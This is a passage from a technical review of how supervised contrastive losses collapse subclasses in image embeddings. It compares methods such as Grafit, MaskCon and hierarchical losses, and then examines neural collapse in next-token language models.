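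On CIFAR-100, the autoencoder accounts for most of the accuracy, reaching 62.9% with no contrastive loss. It gives the probe a second vector that retains the details, rather than restoring them to the contrastive embedding. Chen and colleagues also tested an ordinary autoencoder, which scored 41.4% on CIFAR-10, against 71.4% for the version trained with class labels. They take this as support for their theory that an autoencoder should concentrate on differences within a class. However, cross-entropy alone scored 71.1%, so the labels could account for nearly all of the difference.

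Two further datasets require finer distinctions. On Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of dog breeds, accuracy was 15.0% with the supervised loss, 16.5% with the within-class term added and 20.8% with the full method. On a dataset of bird species, the corresponding figures were 7.8%, 7.5% and 8.8%. Cross-entropy scored about the same as the supervised loss on both datasets. Preventing collapse helped with the dog breeds, but accuracy on them remained low.

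### Why spread alone is not enough

Spreading the dog images apart does not by itself group the spaniels together. If the encoder is unrestricted, any two dog images can swap embeddings without changing the loss, as shown in the section on proofs. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for something that favours keeping each subclass together, and their main candidate is augmentation.

Suppose that two spaniel photographs look more alike after cropping and recolouring. The loss pulls the embedding of each altered copy toward that of its original. If the encoder also gives similar copies similar embeddings, the embeddings of the two originals must also be close, because the distance between them is at most the sum of three short distances: from the first original to its copy, from that copy to the second copy, and from the second copy to its original.

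Removing the augmentations lowered subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 41.7%, which is 10 points below the supervised loss with no spreading term. Without augmentation, the positive in the within-class term is the anchor itself. Its similarity to itself is always 1, so the term can only push dogs apart, including dogs of the same breed. Image networks usually generalise worse without augmentation for other reasons too, so this effect may not account for the whole drop.

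Chen and colleagues also capped the similarity of positives in the supervised loss, so that moving the representations of two dog images closer than a set limit did not lower the loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 35.3%. This fits the same explanation, because the cap removes some of the pressure to collapse but doesn't separate the dogs by breed.

A limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances would also rule out most shuffling. If the distance between two embeddings is never more than $K$ times the pixel distance between the images, then the average distance of spaniels from the spaniel centre is at most $K$ times the average pixel distance between two spaniels. Chen and colleagues estimated $K$ at 0.058 for arbitrary pairs of images and 0.040 for altered copies, so the guarantee is somewhat stronger with augmentation. A similar constant for the autoencoder was 0.041.

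They also measured the ratio of a subclass's spread around its own centre to the spread of its whole class. Their bound on subclass error grows with this ratio, which was as high as 1.94 under the supervised loss, but no higher than 1.05 with the within-class term and 1.03 with the autoencoder. The theory's weakness is that it uses pixel distance. Two spaniels on different backgrounds can differ more in pixels than a spaniel and a terrier on the same lawn, so the bounds may not be very informative about breeds.

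### Why a combined loss can beat both of its parts

Xue and colleagues give a different reason for adding self-supervision. They use β for the weight of the supervised loss, so the β = 0.8 in their CIFAR-100 comparison is α = 0.2 in the notation used here.

Their proof for a linear encoder explains how the mixture can keep features that one loss or the other would drop on its own. Suppose the encoder has four outputs, and the variances are 0.5 for species, 0.7 for fluffiness, and 0.8 and 0.6 for two kinds of background. As before, one output goes to a constant. The smallest-weight solution of the self-supervised loss gives the other three to the features that vary most, so it keeps fluffiness and both backgrounds but loses species. The supervised loss keeps species and loses fluffiness. In the mixture, both losses reward the constant and species, so these take the first two outputs. The other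 two go to the remaining features with the highest variance, the background with variance 0.8 and fluffiness.

Xue and colleagues tested this on the version of CIFAR-100 in which each image carries a random bit in an extra channel.

| Loss | Accuracy on subclasses | Accuracy on broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (α = 0) | 28.13% | 61.10% |
| Mixture (α = 0.2) | 35.72% | 63.94% |
| Self-supervised only (α = 1) | 34.11% | 52.32% |

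The mixture was best on both measures, though it beat the self-supervised loss by only 1.6 points on subclasses. Supervision helped more on handwritten digits with random numbers added, where the digits were the labelled classes. An equal mixture classified 79.37% of the digits correctly, compared with 61.21% for the self-supervised loss.

### Subgroups that a classifier serves badly

Merged subclasses can also harm performance on the broad labels. A classifier may have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare kind of example, and an engineer who wants to fix this first has to find the group. Chen and colleagues tested whether embeddings help with this on three datasets:

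- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and only 5% of the water birds appear on land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity is blonde, and only 6% of the blonde faces are male.
- ISIC asks whether a skin lesion is malignant, and 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch.

They first trained a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss and the class labels. They then clustered the embeddings into presumed subgroups and trained a classifier with GroupDRO, a method that minimizes the highest group loss. If the encoder has merged two subgroups, the clusters cannot match them, and GroupDRO optimizes for the wrong groups.

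The table combines their results with those of Fu and colleagues, who used the within-class term without an autoencoder. The recovery score measures how well the clusters match the real subgroups, and 100 is a perfect match. The worst-group figures are accuracies, except for ISIC, where the figure measures how well the classifier ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

| Measure and method | Waterbirds | ISIC | CelebA |
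|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, supervised loss | 47.1 | 92.5 | 19.4 |
| Recovery, within-class term | 59.0 | 93.8 | 24.8 |
| Recovery, within-class term and autoencoder | 59.0 | 93.8 | 24.8 |
| Worst group, supervised loss | 86.8 | 93.3 | 66.1 |
| Worst group, within-class term | 89.0 | 92.6 | 67.8 |
| Worst group, within-class term and autoencoder | 88.6 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Worst group, GroupDRO with the true subgroup labels | 90.7 | 92.3 | 88.9 |

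The spreading methods recovered the subgroups better on all three datasets. Compared with the supervised loss, they improved worst-group performance by about two points on Waterbirds, lowered it slightly on ISIC, and raised it from 66.1% to 89.4% on CelebA. The CelebA gain is hard to attribute to better recovery. Fu and colleagues report the same recovery score for CelebA but a worst-group accuracy of only 67.8%, so something other than recovery must explain the 21.6-point difference. Chen and colleagues say that recovery and worst-group performance are correlated but not causally linked, and note that their method sometimes beat GroupDRO with the true labels.

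Fu and colleagues also found that, in the version of CIFAR-100 with subclasses of unequal size, the common subclasses formed tight clusters while the rare ones were scattered across the embedding space. They explain this with a thought experiment in which an encoder trains on a random part of the data. Common subclasses nearly always appear in that part, so the loss determines where they go. A rare subclass may be missing, in which case the encoder places its members as it would any unfamiliar image.

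Distance from the rest of the class can therefore help to find rare subclasses, but mislabelled images also tend to be far from the rest. Fu and colleagues used this distance to correct wrong labels, giving each outlying image the label of the nearest cluster. This rule could also wrongly relabel images from rare subclasses.

### Transfer to other datasets

Before these tests, researchers had studied the broader question of how well features trained on one set of labels work for other tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares supervised training objectives by how well their features transfer. It builds on earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that two common training techniques, dropout and label smoothing, made features transfer worse. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing trains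 a classifier to be slightly less than certain. Chen and colleagues used both in their coarse-to-fine experiments, which may have lowered all of their scores.

In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet with five different losses and tested them on 12 datasets, including diseased crops, satellite images, chest X-rays and sketches. With a linear probe, a combination of the supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses beat cross-entropy by 5.63 points on average. Its advantage over the supervised contrastive loss alone was "small but consistent". When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the combination averaged 88.56% and the supervised contrastive loss alone averaged 88.31%.

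Islam and colleagues suggested that the contrastive networks transferred better partly because they kept more variation within classes. They gave each loss its own projection head because training failed to converge with a shared one. The proofs about mixtures assume that both losses act on the same vectors, so they do not directly apply to these networks.

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* tests the link with variation more directly by changing α while holding the temperature at 0.1. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and fitted linear probes on 11 other datasets. The table gives the average accuracy and three of the individual results, in percent.

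| α | Within-class variance | Average of 11 datasets | Dog breeds | Bird species | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00 | 62.04 | 36.05 | 57.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16 | 62.10 | 35.45 | 59.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42 | 62.39 | 37.35 | 59.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 | 62.78 | 38.48 | 60.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72 | 61.56 | 35.99 | 61.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 | 60.73 | 36.46 | 62.72 |
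| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06 | 46.19 | 30.40 | 62.02 |

An equal mixture of the supervised and self-supervised losses was best on average, but only 1.06 points better than the supervised loss alone. Dropping the labels altogether lowered the average by 6 points. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the supervised loss did much worse than the self-supervised one. The likely reason is that ImageNet's categories are already narrow, and many are single dog breeds. Such labels teach a network the differences that the dog test measures, and accuracy on dogs fell by 16 points without them. ImageNet has few categories for prepared dishes, and on food the self-supervised loss beat the supervised one by 4 points.

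In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was lowest at a within-class variance of zero and highest at roughly 0.4 to 0.8. On ImageNet-100 the best average came at a variance of 0.133, so no single target variance suits every task.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

The next table compares the supervised contrastive loss with a mixture of supervised and self-supervised losses in five of these experiments.

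| Experiment | Training labels | Test | Supervised | Mixture | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 | Subclasses | 51.8 | 77.6 | +25.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20 | Subclasses | 56.1 | 55.7 | −0.4 |
| Xue and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20 | Subclasses | 26.1 | 41.4 | +15.3 |
| *A Theoretical Framework*, ImageNet-100 | 100 | 11 other datasets | 68.0 | 69.1 | +1.1 |
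| Islam and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | 12 other datasets, whole network retrained | 88.3 | 88.6 | +0.3 |

Differences between the test tasks explain much of the range in results. Coarse-to-fine tests require exactly the information that the training labels leave out. The transfer tests mix distinctions that the labels cover with others that are largely unrelated to the labels. Retraining the whole network shrinks the effect further, because the network can relearn what it had lost.

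The two CIFAR-100 rows are harder to reconcile because they use the same images, labels and test. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs, long after its subclass accuracy had peaked. Chen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer for 600 epochs and added cross-entropy, dropout and label smoothing. Their supervised network scored 30 points higher on the subclasses, which left much less for a self-supervised term to recover. Adding cross-entropy doesn't fully protect against the loss, because their CIFAR-10 network had it too and still lost most. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes to the difference is unknown.

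The results also depend on which layer is measured. The within-class variances for ImageNet-100 come from the output of the projection head on training images, while the accuracies come from the encoder with the head removed. At α = 0 the head's output had almost collapsed, yet the encoder still averaged 68% accuracy on other datasets. In the 2024 experiments by Xue and colleagues, moving the probe from before the head to after it lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-100 subclasses by about 10 points, compared with the 15-point gain from their combined loss.

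## Tests of losses that grade similarity within a class

Adding a self-supervised term does not change the supervised loss, which still treats every other dog as an equally good positive for a spaniel. Several methods change the supervised loss so that some dogs count as more similar than others. If the training images have only broad labels, these methods must get the degrees of similarity from augmentations or from what the network has already learned. If the images also have narrow labels, the loss can use the label hierarchy directly.

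### Instance and class terms together

Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020), in *Grafit*, train on broad labels with the sum of a class term and an instance term. The class term is

$$\ell_i^{\mathrm{class}} = -\log \sum_{p \in P(i)} q_{ip}$$

where $q_{ip}$ is the same fraction as before, computed over stored embeddings of the whole training set. The usual supervised loss aims at an equal share for every positive, but this term only requires the positives to have a large share together. If $Q$ is their combined share, the pull on each positive is $q_{ip}(1/Q-1)$, before division by the temperature, so the closest dogs get the strongest pull. Full collapse still gives the lowest value, as it does for the usual supervised loss.

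The instance term rewards similarity between the embeddings of altered copies of one image, with one copy embedded by a slowly updated version of the network. It has no negatives, so it does not push the embeddings of other dogs away. Giving every image the same embedding would also satisfy the term, but in practice networks trained this way keep a good deal of detail.

Touvron and colleagues grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 127 broad classes. To test the embeddings, they classified each new image by a vote among its nearest training images, using narrow labels that the network had not seen. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the narrow categories.

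| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.8 | 54.7 |
| Class term only | 72.2 | 55.4 |
| Instance term only | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| Cross-entropy and instance term | 76.9 | 65.0 |
| Class and instance terms (Grafit) | 77.7 | 69.1 |

The class term, which favours the nearest examples of the same class, barely improves on cross-entropy by itself. Adding the instance term, which encourages the model to keep details, gains 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 on ImageNet.

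The broad labels also have to be reasonably specific. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled at seven taxonomic levels, Grafit identified 42.7% of species after training on labels for 272 orders, 10 percentage points more than a rival method that retrains on clusters of its own embeddings. After training on labels for only six kingdoms, Grafit identified 20.4%, compared with the rival's 21.8%.

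### Separating subclasses by angle

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, combine cross-entropy on the broad labels with a self-supervised loss whose negatives all come from the anchor's class. The two conflict, because cross-entropy pulls every dog toward the classifier's weight vector for "dog", while the self-supervised loss pushes the dogs apart and so away from that vector. To reduce the conflict, they replace each embedding $z$ in the self-supervised loss with

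$$A(z) = \frac{z-w}{\lVert z-w\rVert}$$

where $w$ is the class's weight vector, scaled to length one. $A(z)$ gives the direction from the class vector to the dog but not the distance. Spaniels can then lie on one side of the class vector and terriers on another, however close both are to it.

The contrastive term does not stop the dogs' representations from shrinking toward the class vector, because moving them all halfway there in a straight line leaves their directions from that vector unchanged. Breed differences could therefore become hard to detect in the layer where the loss acts. Bukchin and colleagues discard the projection head before testing, which should limit this effect.

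Their test gives a simple classifier one labelled image of each narrow category. On Living-17, a part of ImageNet with 17 broad and 68 narrow animal categories, accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 37.4% for cross-entropy training with the same projection head. The gains on three similar datasets were 6 to 11 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 27.4% for the better cross-entropy baseline. None of these baselines is the supervised contrastive loss.

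The angular step helped most when the negatives came from the anchor's own class. On Living-17, it raised accuracy from 36.1% to 45.1% with those negatives, but only from 41.6% to 42.6% with negatives from all classes.

The gain on Living-17 comes from telling broad classes apart as well as subclasses. Compared with the baseline that had a projection head, accuracy on the broad classes rose from 50.8% to 84.3%, while accuracy among the four narrow categories of one broad class rose only from 46.6% to 48.8%. Compared with the baseline without the head, broad accuracy rose less, from 81.4% to 84.3%, and accuracy within a class rose more, from 37.0% to 48.8%.

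Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, combine the same two kinds of loss without the angular step. They prove a lower bound on the probability that a simple classifier assigns to the correct narrow category. The theorem requires only that the narrow categories are equal in size and fit inside the broad ones, so, like Luthra and colleagues' bound, it would apply equally to random groups of dogs.

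### Soft positives

Feng and Patras (2023), in *MaskCon*, change the weights of the positives themselves. Another image $j$ with the anchor's label gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{s_{ij}-\max_k s_{ik}}{T}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to an altered copy of the anchor, the maximum runs over the other images in the class, and $T$ is a second temperature. The anchor's own copy and its nearest neighbour in the class both get a weight of 1, and images from other classes get zero. After scaling the weights to add up to one, which gives targets $t_{ij}$, the loss is

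$$\ell_i = -\sum_j t_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

A very large $T$ makes all the weights equal, as in the ordinary supervised loss. When $T$ is close to zero, only the anchor's copy and its nearest neighbour count.

Suppose the anchor is a spaniel, and the batch contains an altered copy of it and four other dogs. The similarities are in the table. Both temperatures are 0.1, and the cats are far enough away to ignore. As before, the pulls and pushes are coefficients before division by τ.

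| Image | Similarity | Target, ordinary | Target, graded | Ordinary loss | Graded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's own copy | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.397 | push 0.441 | push 0.245 |
| Spaniel A | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.397 | push 0.036 | pull 0.161 |
| Spaniel B | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.146 | pull 0.113 | pull 0.059 |
| Terrier A | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.054 | pull 0.168 | pull 0.022 |
| Terrier B | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.007 | pull 0.196 | pull 0.003 |

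The ordinary loss pulls hardest on the most distant terrier because that dog is furthest below its equal share. The two terriers receive about 76% of the total pull under the ordinary loss and about 10% under the graded loss, where most of the pull goes to the nearest spaniel.

### When the similarities miss the distinction

The graded loss helps in this example because the spaniels were already closer to the anchor. Suppose instead that the network mainly responds to pose, and the two terriers are sitting like the anchor while the spaniels are standing. If the terriers have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 and the spaniels 0.6 and 0.4, the numbers in the table stay the same but the breeds swap places. The loss now treats the nearest terrier and the anchor's own copy as equally good positives, which strengthens the grouping by pose.

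Feng and Patras prove a bound on the error on new data, which grows with the distance between the targets used and the ideal ones. In the example, the ideal targets are one third each for the anchor's copy and the two spaniels. Equal targets are 0.37 away from this ideal. The graded targets are 0.21 away when similarity follows breed, but 0.61 away when it follows pose. Grading therefore lowers the bound only if the similarities are already informative.

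They tested the method with a ResNet-18 and measured how often a test image's nearest neighbour had the same narrow label. Their version of Grafit mixes the ordinary supervised and self-supervised losses and is not Touvron and colleagues' exact method, so comparing their method with it shows what grading adds to a mixture.

| Dataset | Broad classes | Supervised loss | Mixture | MaskCon | Trained on narrow labels |
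|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight CIFAR-10 categories, vehicles and animals | 2 | 73.8 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| Same categories, mixed groups | 2 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 12 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 34.0 |
| Online products, new products | 12 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 83.9 |
| Online products, same products | 12 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
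| Car models | 8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 78.1 |

MaskCon beat the supervised loss on every dataset, by 3 to 20 points. It beat the mixture by 0.03 to 6 points, though part of that lead may come from tuning, since MaskCon has two adjustable settings and the mixture has one. On CIFAR-100, the three methods nearly tied on a looser test, which measured the share of images with at least one correct match among their ten nearest neighbours. MaskCon scored 89.3%, the mixture 89.2% and the supervised loss 89.1%.

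The scores also roughly indicate how reliable the graded weights are, because the nearest neighbour in the class gets the largest weight. For cars, the nearest neighbour was the wrong model for more than half of the test images, even after training. The weights may be wrong less often, since they only compare images with the same broad label. Still, MaskCon scored 33 points below training on narrow labels on the car images, compared with 6 points below on CIFAR-100. Feng and Patras suggest that augmentations that erase colour may also contribute to such gaps.

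### Recovering detail from earlier layers

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels*, found that the fine detail in a network trained on broad labels fades from layer to layer, with the largest loss in the deepest layer. They keep Bukchin and colleagues' loss and add two terms:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + L_{\mathrm{angle}} + a\,(L_{\mathrm{rec}} + L_{\mathrm{align}})$$

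The reconstruction term $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ trains the network to rebuild the image, as Chen and colleagues' autoencoder does. Here, however, earlier layers supply the background and position, so the final embedding can mainly represent the object. The alignment term $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ keeps the final embedding similar to the features of the middle layers, which retain more of the subclass information.

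They also change the classifier used at test time. Given one labelled spaniel, the method infers its broad class from the nearest training images, then collects 100 similar images from that class and uses them as extra spaniel examples. This step depends on learned similarity, as MaskCon's weights do.

| Method, one labelled image per narrow category | Living-17 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bukchin and colleagues, published result | 45.1 | 29.8 |
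| Same loss, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 45.6 | 33.8 |
| Plus reconstruction and alignment | 48.7 | 37.4 |
| Plus the changed classifier | 53.4 | 39.0 |

On Living-17, the changed classifier accounts for 4.7 of the 7.8 points gained over the retrained old loss. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for only 1.6 of 5.2 points, but the retrained old loss had already scored 4 points above its published result. On Nonliving-26, a similar dataset of objects, however, the full method scored 49.7%, compared with 50.1% for an earlier method.

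### When the label hierarchy is known

With labels at several levels, the loss no longer has to guess which dogs are alike. The main method comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Use All The Labels*. In outline, it adds up a supervised contrastive loss for each level $l$:

$$L = \sum_l \lambda_l\, L_l^{\mathrm{sup}}$$

The weight $\lambda_l$ is larger for narrower levels, so the loss pulls two spaniels together more strongly than a spaniel and a terrier. A second component raises the loss of some pairs so that a pair sharing only a broad label never has a lower loss than a pair sharing a narrow one.

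*Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025), which applies the idea to satellite images, gives a formula for the weights. With $L$ levels, numbered from broad to narrow, $\lambda_l$ is proportional to $\exp(1/(L+1-l))$. For two levels, species and breed, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62. Suppose the anchor is a spaniel and its batch holds one other spaniel and one terrier. Both are positives for species, but only the other spaniel is a positive for breed, so the combined targets are 0.81 for the spaniel and 0.19 for the terrier. If the cats' share is negligible and τ = 0.1, the anchor's loss is lowest when the other spaniel is about 0.15 more similar to it than the terrier is, so collapsing all the dogs to one point no longer gives the lowest loss.

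Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the supervised contrastive loss on photographs and on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional object models.

| Test | Supervised loss | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, narrow categories | 78.70 | 79.14 |
| iNaturalist, species | 57.28 | 59.40 |
| ModelNet40, object categories | 81.60 | 88.46 |
| Clothing, categories seen in training | 81.46 | 80.52 |
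| Clothing, new categories | 73.93 | 75.29 |

The largest improvement on clothing came within categories. Zhang and colleagues clustered the images in each category and scored how well the clusters matched individual products, where 1 is a perfect match. The hierarchical loss scored 0.81, the self-supervised SimCLR scored 0.73, and the supervised loss scored 0.68. But the hierarchical method also trained on additional labels, so some or all of its gain may come from those labels rather than from grading similarity.

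*Feature Identification for Hierarchical Contrastive Learning* (Ott, Vysotskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter comparison on CIFAR-100. Its supervised contrastive baseline reached 75.26%, which is too high for a network trained only on the 20 broad labels, so it was probably trained on the narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues' loss reached 75.95%, and Ott and colleagues' own version reached 76.19%. If the baseline did have the narrow labels, adding the hierarchy improved the result by less than one point. On ModelNet40, where some categories have 2 subcategories and others have 26, Zhang and colleagues' loss reached 90.2%, a point below the supervised baseline.

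Ott and colleagues' version learns which parts of the embedding matter at each level and applies that level's loss only to those parts. It reached 92.42% on ModelNet40. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) also separates the levels, but uses a different projection head for each.

The newest method, from *Beyond Flat Labels* (Tao, Sastry and colleagues, 2026), fine-tunes BioCLIP, a large encoder already trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. Ordinary image-text training treats every name except the photograph's own as a negative, so a photograph of a lion may be pushed away from the name of its own order. The new method compares names only with others at the same taxonomic level and weights all seven levels equally. The grading comes from how many positive names two photographs share. Two of the same species share all seven, while two from the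 same order but different families share four.

The table gives percent accuracy on iNaturalist 2021. RCME is an earlier method that also fine-tuned BioCLIP on the same data. The hyperbolic version uses a curved space that suits categories arranged in a tree.

| Model | Kingdom | Order | Family | Species | Average of seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 86.3 | 27.0 | 30.4 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
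| RCME | 86.3 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| Tao and colleagues | 98.9 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| Tao and colleagues, hyperbolic | 99.0 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 51.4 | 79.0 |

### Strong pretrained encoders

Tao and colleagues' results show that a hierarchical loss can improve even a strong encoder. Most of the gain was at the middle levels of the hierarchy, where BioCLIP was poor at matching photographs to names. At the species level, the gain was 12 points in ordinary space but less than 1 point in hyperbolic space. On CrypticBio, a set of species that look alike, the gain was 3.7 points in ordinary space and 13.3 in hyperbolic space. These are gains over BioCLIP, not over a supervised contrastive loss on the same data.

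In every test except ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last block and a projection head. There is less evidence for the methods that use only broad labels, because their designers tested them on ResNets. Bukchin and colleagues compared their method with a self-supervised network trained on all of ImageNet, which scored 40.3% on Living-17, about 5 points below their method. That comparison shows the value of broad labels, but not what the angular loss would add to a stronger encoder.

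A strong encoder may also have less need for a loss that grades similarity within a class. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 214 million images with taxonomic labels and found that it preserved differences within a species, such as sex and life stage. These differences were nearly orthogonal to the differences between species, and the variants within a species became easier to separate as the training data grew. However, the labels covered about 952,000 taxa, whereas the supervised loss does worst with a few broad classes.

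### Effects on the broad task

Keeping subclasses apart usually reduced accuracy on the broad labels little or not at all. That accuracy rose in Bukchin and colleagues' tests. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the largest drop was 0.9 points, on familiar clothing categories. On iNaturalist, Grafit identified the taxonomic order correctly 87.1% of the time after training on orders and 87.3% after training on species.

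Training on narrower labels made searches worse at finding every member of a broad category. Touvron and colleagues measured how highly a search ranks all the images from the same kingdom as the query, on a scale where 100 means they all come first. Grafit scored 98.6 after training on kingdoms but only 55.5 after training on species. A search for a beetle can return other beetles first and still rank many plants above distant animals. The class term alone showed nearly the same drop, from 97.6 to 55.0, so the narrower labels caused it, not the instance term. When both methods trained and searched at the level of orders, Grafit scored 88.3 and the class term alone 77.9.

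## Measurements of language models trained to predict the next token

The people who trained the image networks in the earlier sections had to decide which images count as alike. Most language models train without that decision. They learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, called its context, without labels that group spaniels and terriers as dogs. Their loss still has almost the same formula as a contrastive loss, so these models might collapse too.

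### The next-token loss as a contrastive loss

A language model turns each context into a hidden state $h$ at its last layer, and it stores an output vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. If the true next token is $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(h \cdot w_y)}{\sum_v \exp(h \cdot w_v)}$$

The next-token cross-entropy loss is the InfoNCE formula with the hidden state as the anchor, the true token's output vector as the positive and all other output vectors as negatives. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) rewrites the loss as the logarithm of $1+\sum_{v\neq y}\exp(h\cdot w_v-h\cdot w_y)$, which resembles an older contrastive loss for images. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) reduces van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive method and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 to one general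 form.

The gradient also has the familiar shape. If $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p_y-1)\,w_y + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v\, w_v$$

Suppose the context is "the CEO said the deal was" and the next word is "done". If the model gives "done" a probability of 0.6, "complete" 0.3 and all other words a combined 0.1, training pulls the hidden state toward "done" with weight 0.4 and pushes it away from "complete" with weight 0.3. Most of the push is away from the near-synonym, as it was with the terrier at a low temperature.

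The next-token loss differs from contrastive losses, though. It compares a hidden state only with output vectors, never with the hidden state of another text, so two contexts move together only because similar output vectors attract them. The vectors have no fixed length, so the model can sharpen its predictions by making them longer. The target is also a token rather than a category, so when the next word is "spaniel", "terrier" is a negative just as "Tuesday" is.

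*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two sentences whose representations next-token training can merge. One describes a corporate merger and ends with the CEO saying the deal was done. The other describes a patient's recovery and ends with the surgeon saying the procedure was done. Just before the last word, both sentences could continue in nearly the same ways, so their hidden states may be close even though the sentences have little else in common.

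They also cut long documents in two and tried to match the halves by their embeddings. Averaged hidden states did well only in the earliest layers. Averages of the value vectors, which the attention mechanism passes between positions, improved with depth and did better than hidden states in the deeper layers. This fits the idea that late hidden states mostly serve to predict the next token.

### What neural collapse would predict

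If each next token is a class, full neural collapse would give every context followed by "done" the same hidden state. The average hidden states for different tokens would form a simplex, with every pair equally far apart. "Spaniel" would be as far from "terrier" as from "Tuesday", so the distances would not reflect how words are related.

Language modeling violates the conditions under which researchers usually expect neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: no more classes than the number of dimensions plus one, equally common classes, one correct label for each input, and training that continues after the errors have stopped. The vocabularies of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 have about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens, far more than their hidden states have dimensions. Some tokens are much more common than others, and most models are trained on the same text only a few times.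 The same text can also be followed by different tokens. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, and found that their representations moved partway toward collapse. As models became wider and trained for longer, the variance among contexts with the same next token fell relative to the distances between token averages. Models with less of this variance predicted new text better. The token averages also spread more evenly over the sphere, though they could not form a simplex because the stories contain 29,233 different tokens and the widest model had 1,024 dimensions. In larger models, the similarity between token averages was lower on average but varied more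 from pair to pair, so the remaining similarity was concentrated in certain pairs of tokens.

One part of neural collapse, the alignment of output vectors with token averages, did not develop with model size. Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Within-token variance accounted for about 19% of the differences in loss on new text, and the evenness of the spread for about 49%. The link with accuracy is therefore not just a side effect of size, at least for that model.

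### Contexts that share next words

Besides preventing collapse, ambiguity about the next word can group contexts by meaning, because related contexts tend to allow some of the same next words. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with the free-point method from the section on proofs, assuming at least as many dimensions as tokens and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

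Under these assumptions, the scores $h\cdot w_v$ split into two parts. One part keeps growing during training and depends only on which tokens ever follow a context, not on how often. The other stays finite and determines those tokens' probabilities. Contexts with the same set of next tokens therefore end up with representations that point in the same direction, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ.

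Suppose "spaniel" and "terrier" are the only words that follow two contexts, in a ratio of 9:1 after the first and 1:9 after the second. To predict these ratios, a model must score "spaniel" log 9, or about 2.2, above "terrier" in the first context and the same amount below it in the second. It can do this if the two hidden states share a large first coordinate $r$ and have second coordinates of 1.1 and −1.1, and the output vectors of the two words differ only in the second coordinate, by 2. The predictions are then correct for any $r$, but the cosine between the hidden states rises from 0.91 at $r=5$ to 0.999 at $r=50$. As $r$ grows, the distinction therefore becomes hidden, in the terms of the first section, but not absent.

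For other pairs of contexts, the similarity after centring can be approximated from the overlap between their sets of next words. With a large vocabulary, a context followed by "spaniel" or "terrier" has a cosine of about 0.71 with a context followed only by "spaniel", and about 0 with one followed only by "Tuesday". This pattern matched the hidden states of a four-layer transformer that Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trained on about 400 distinct contexts with 104 tokens.

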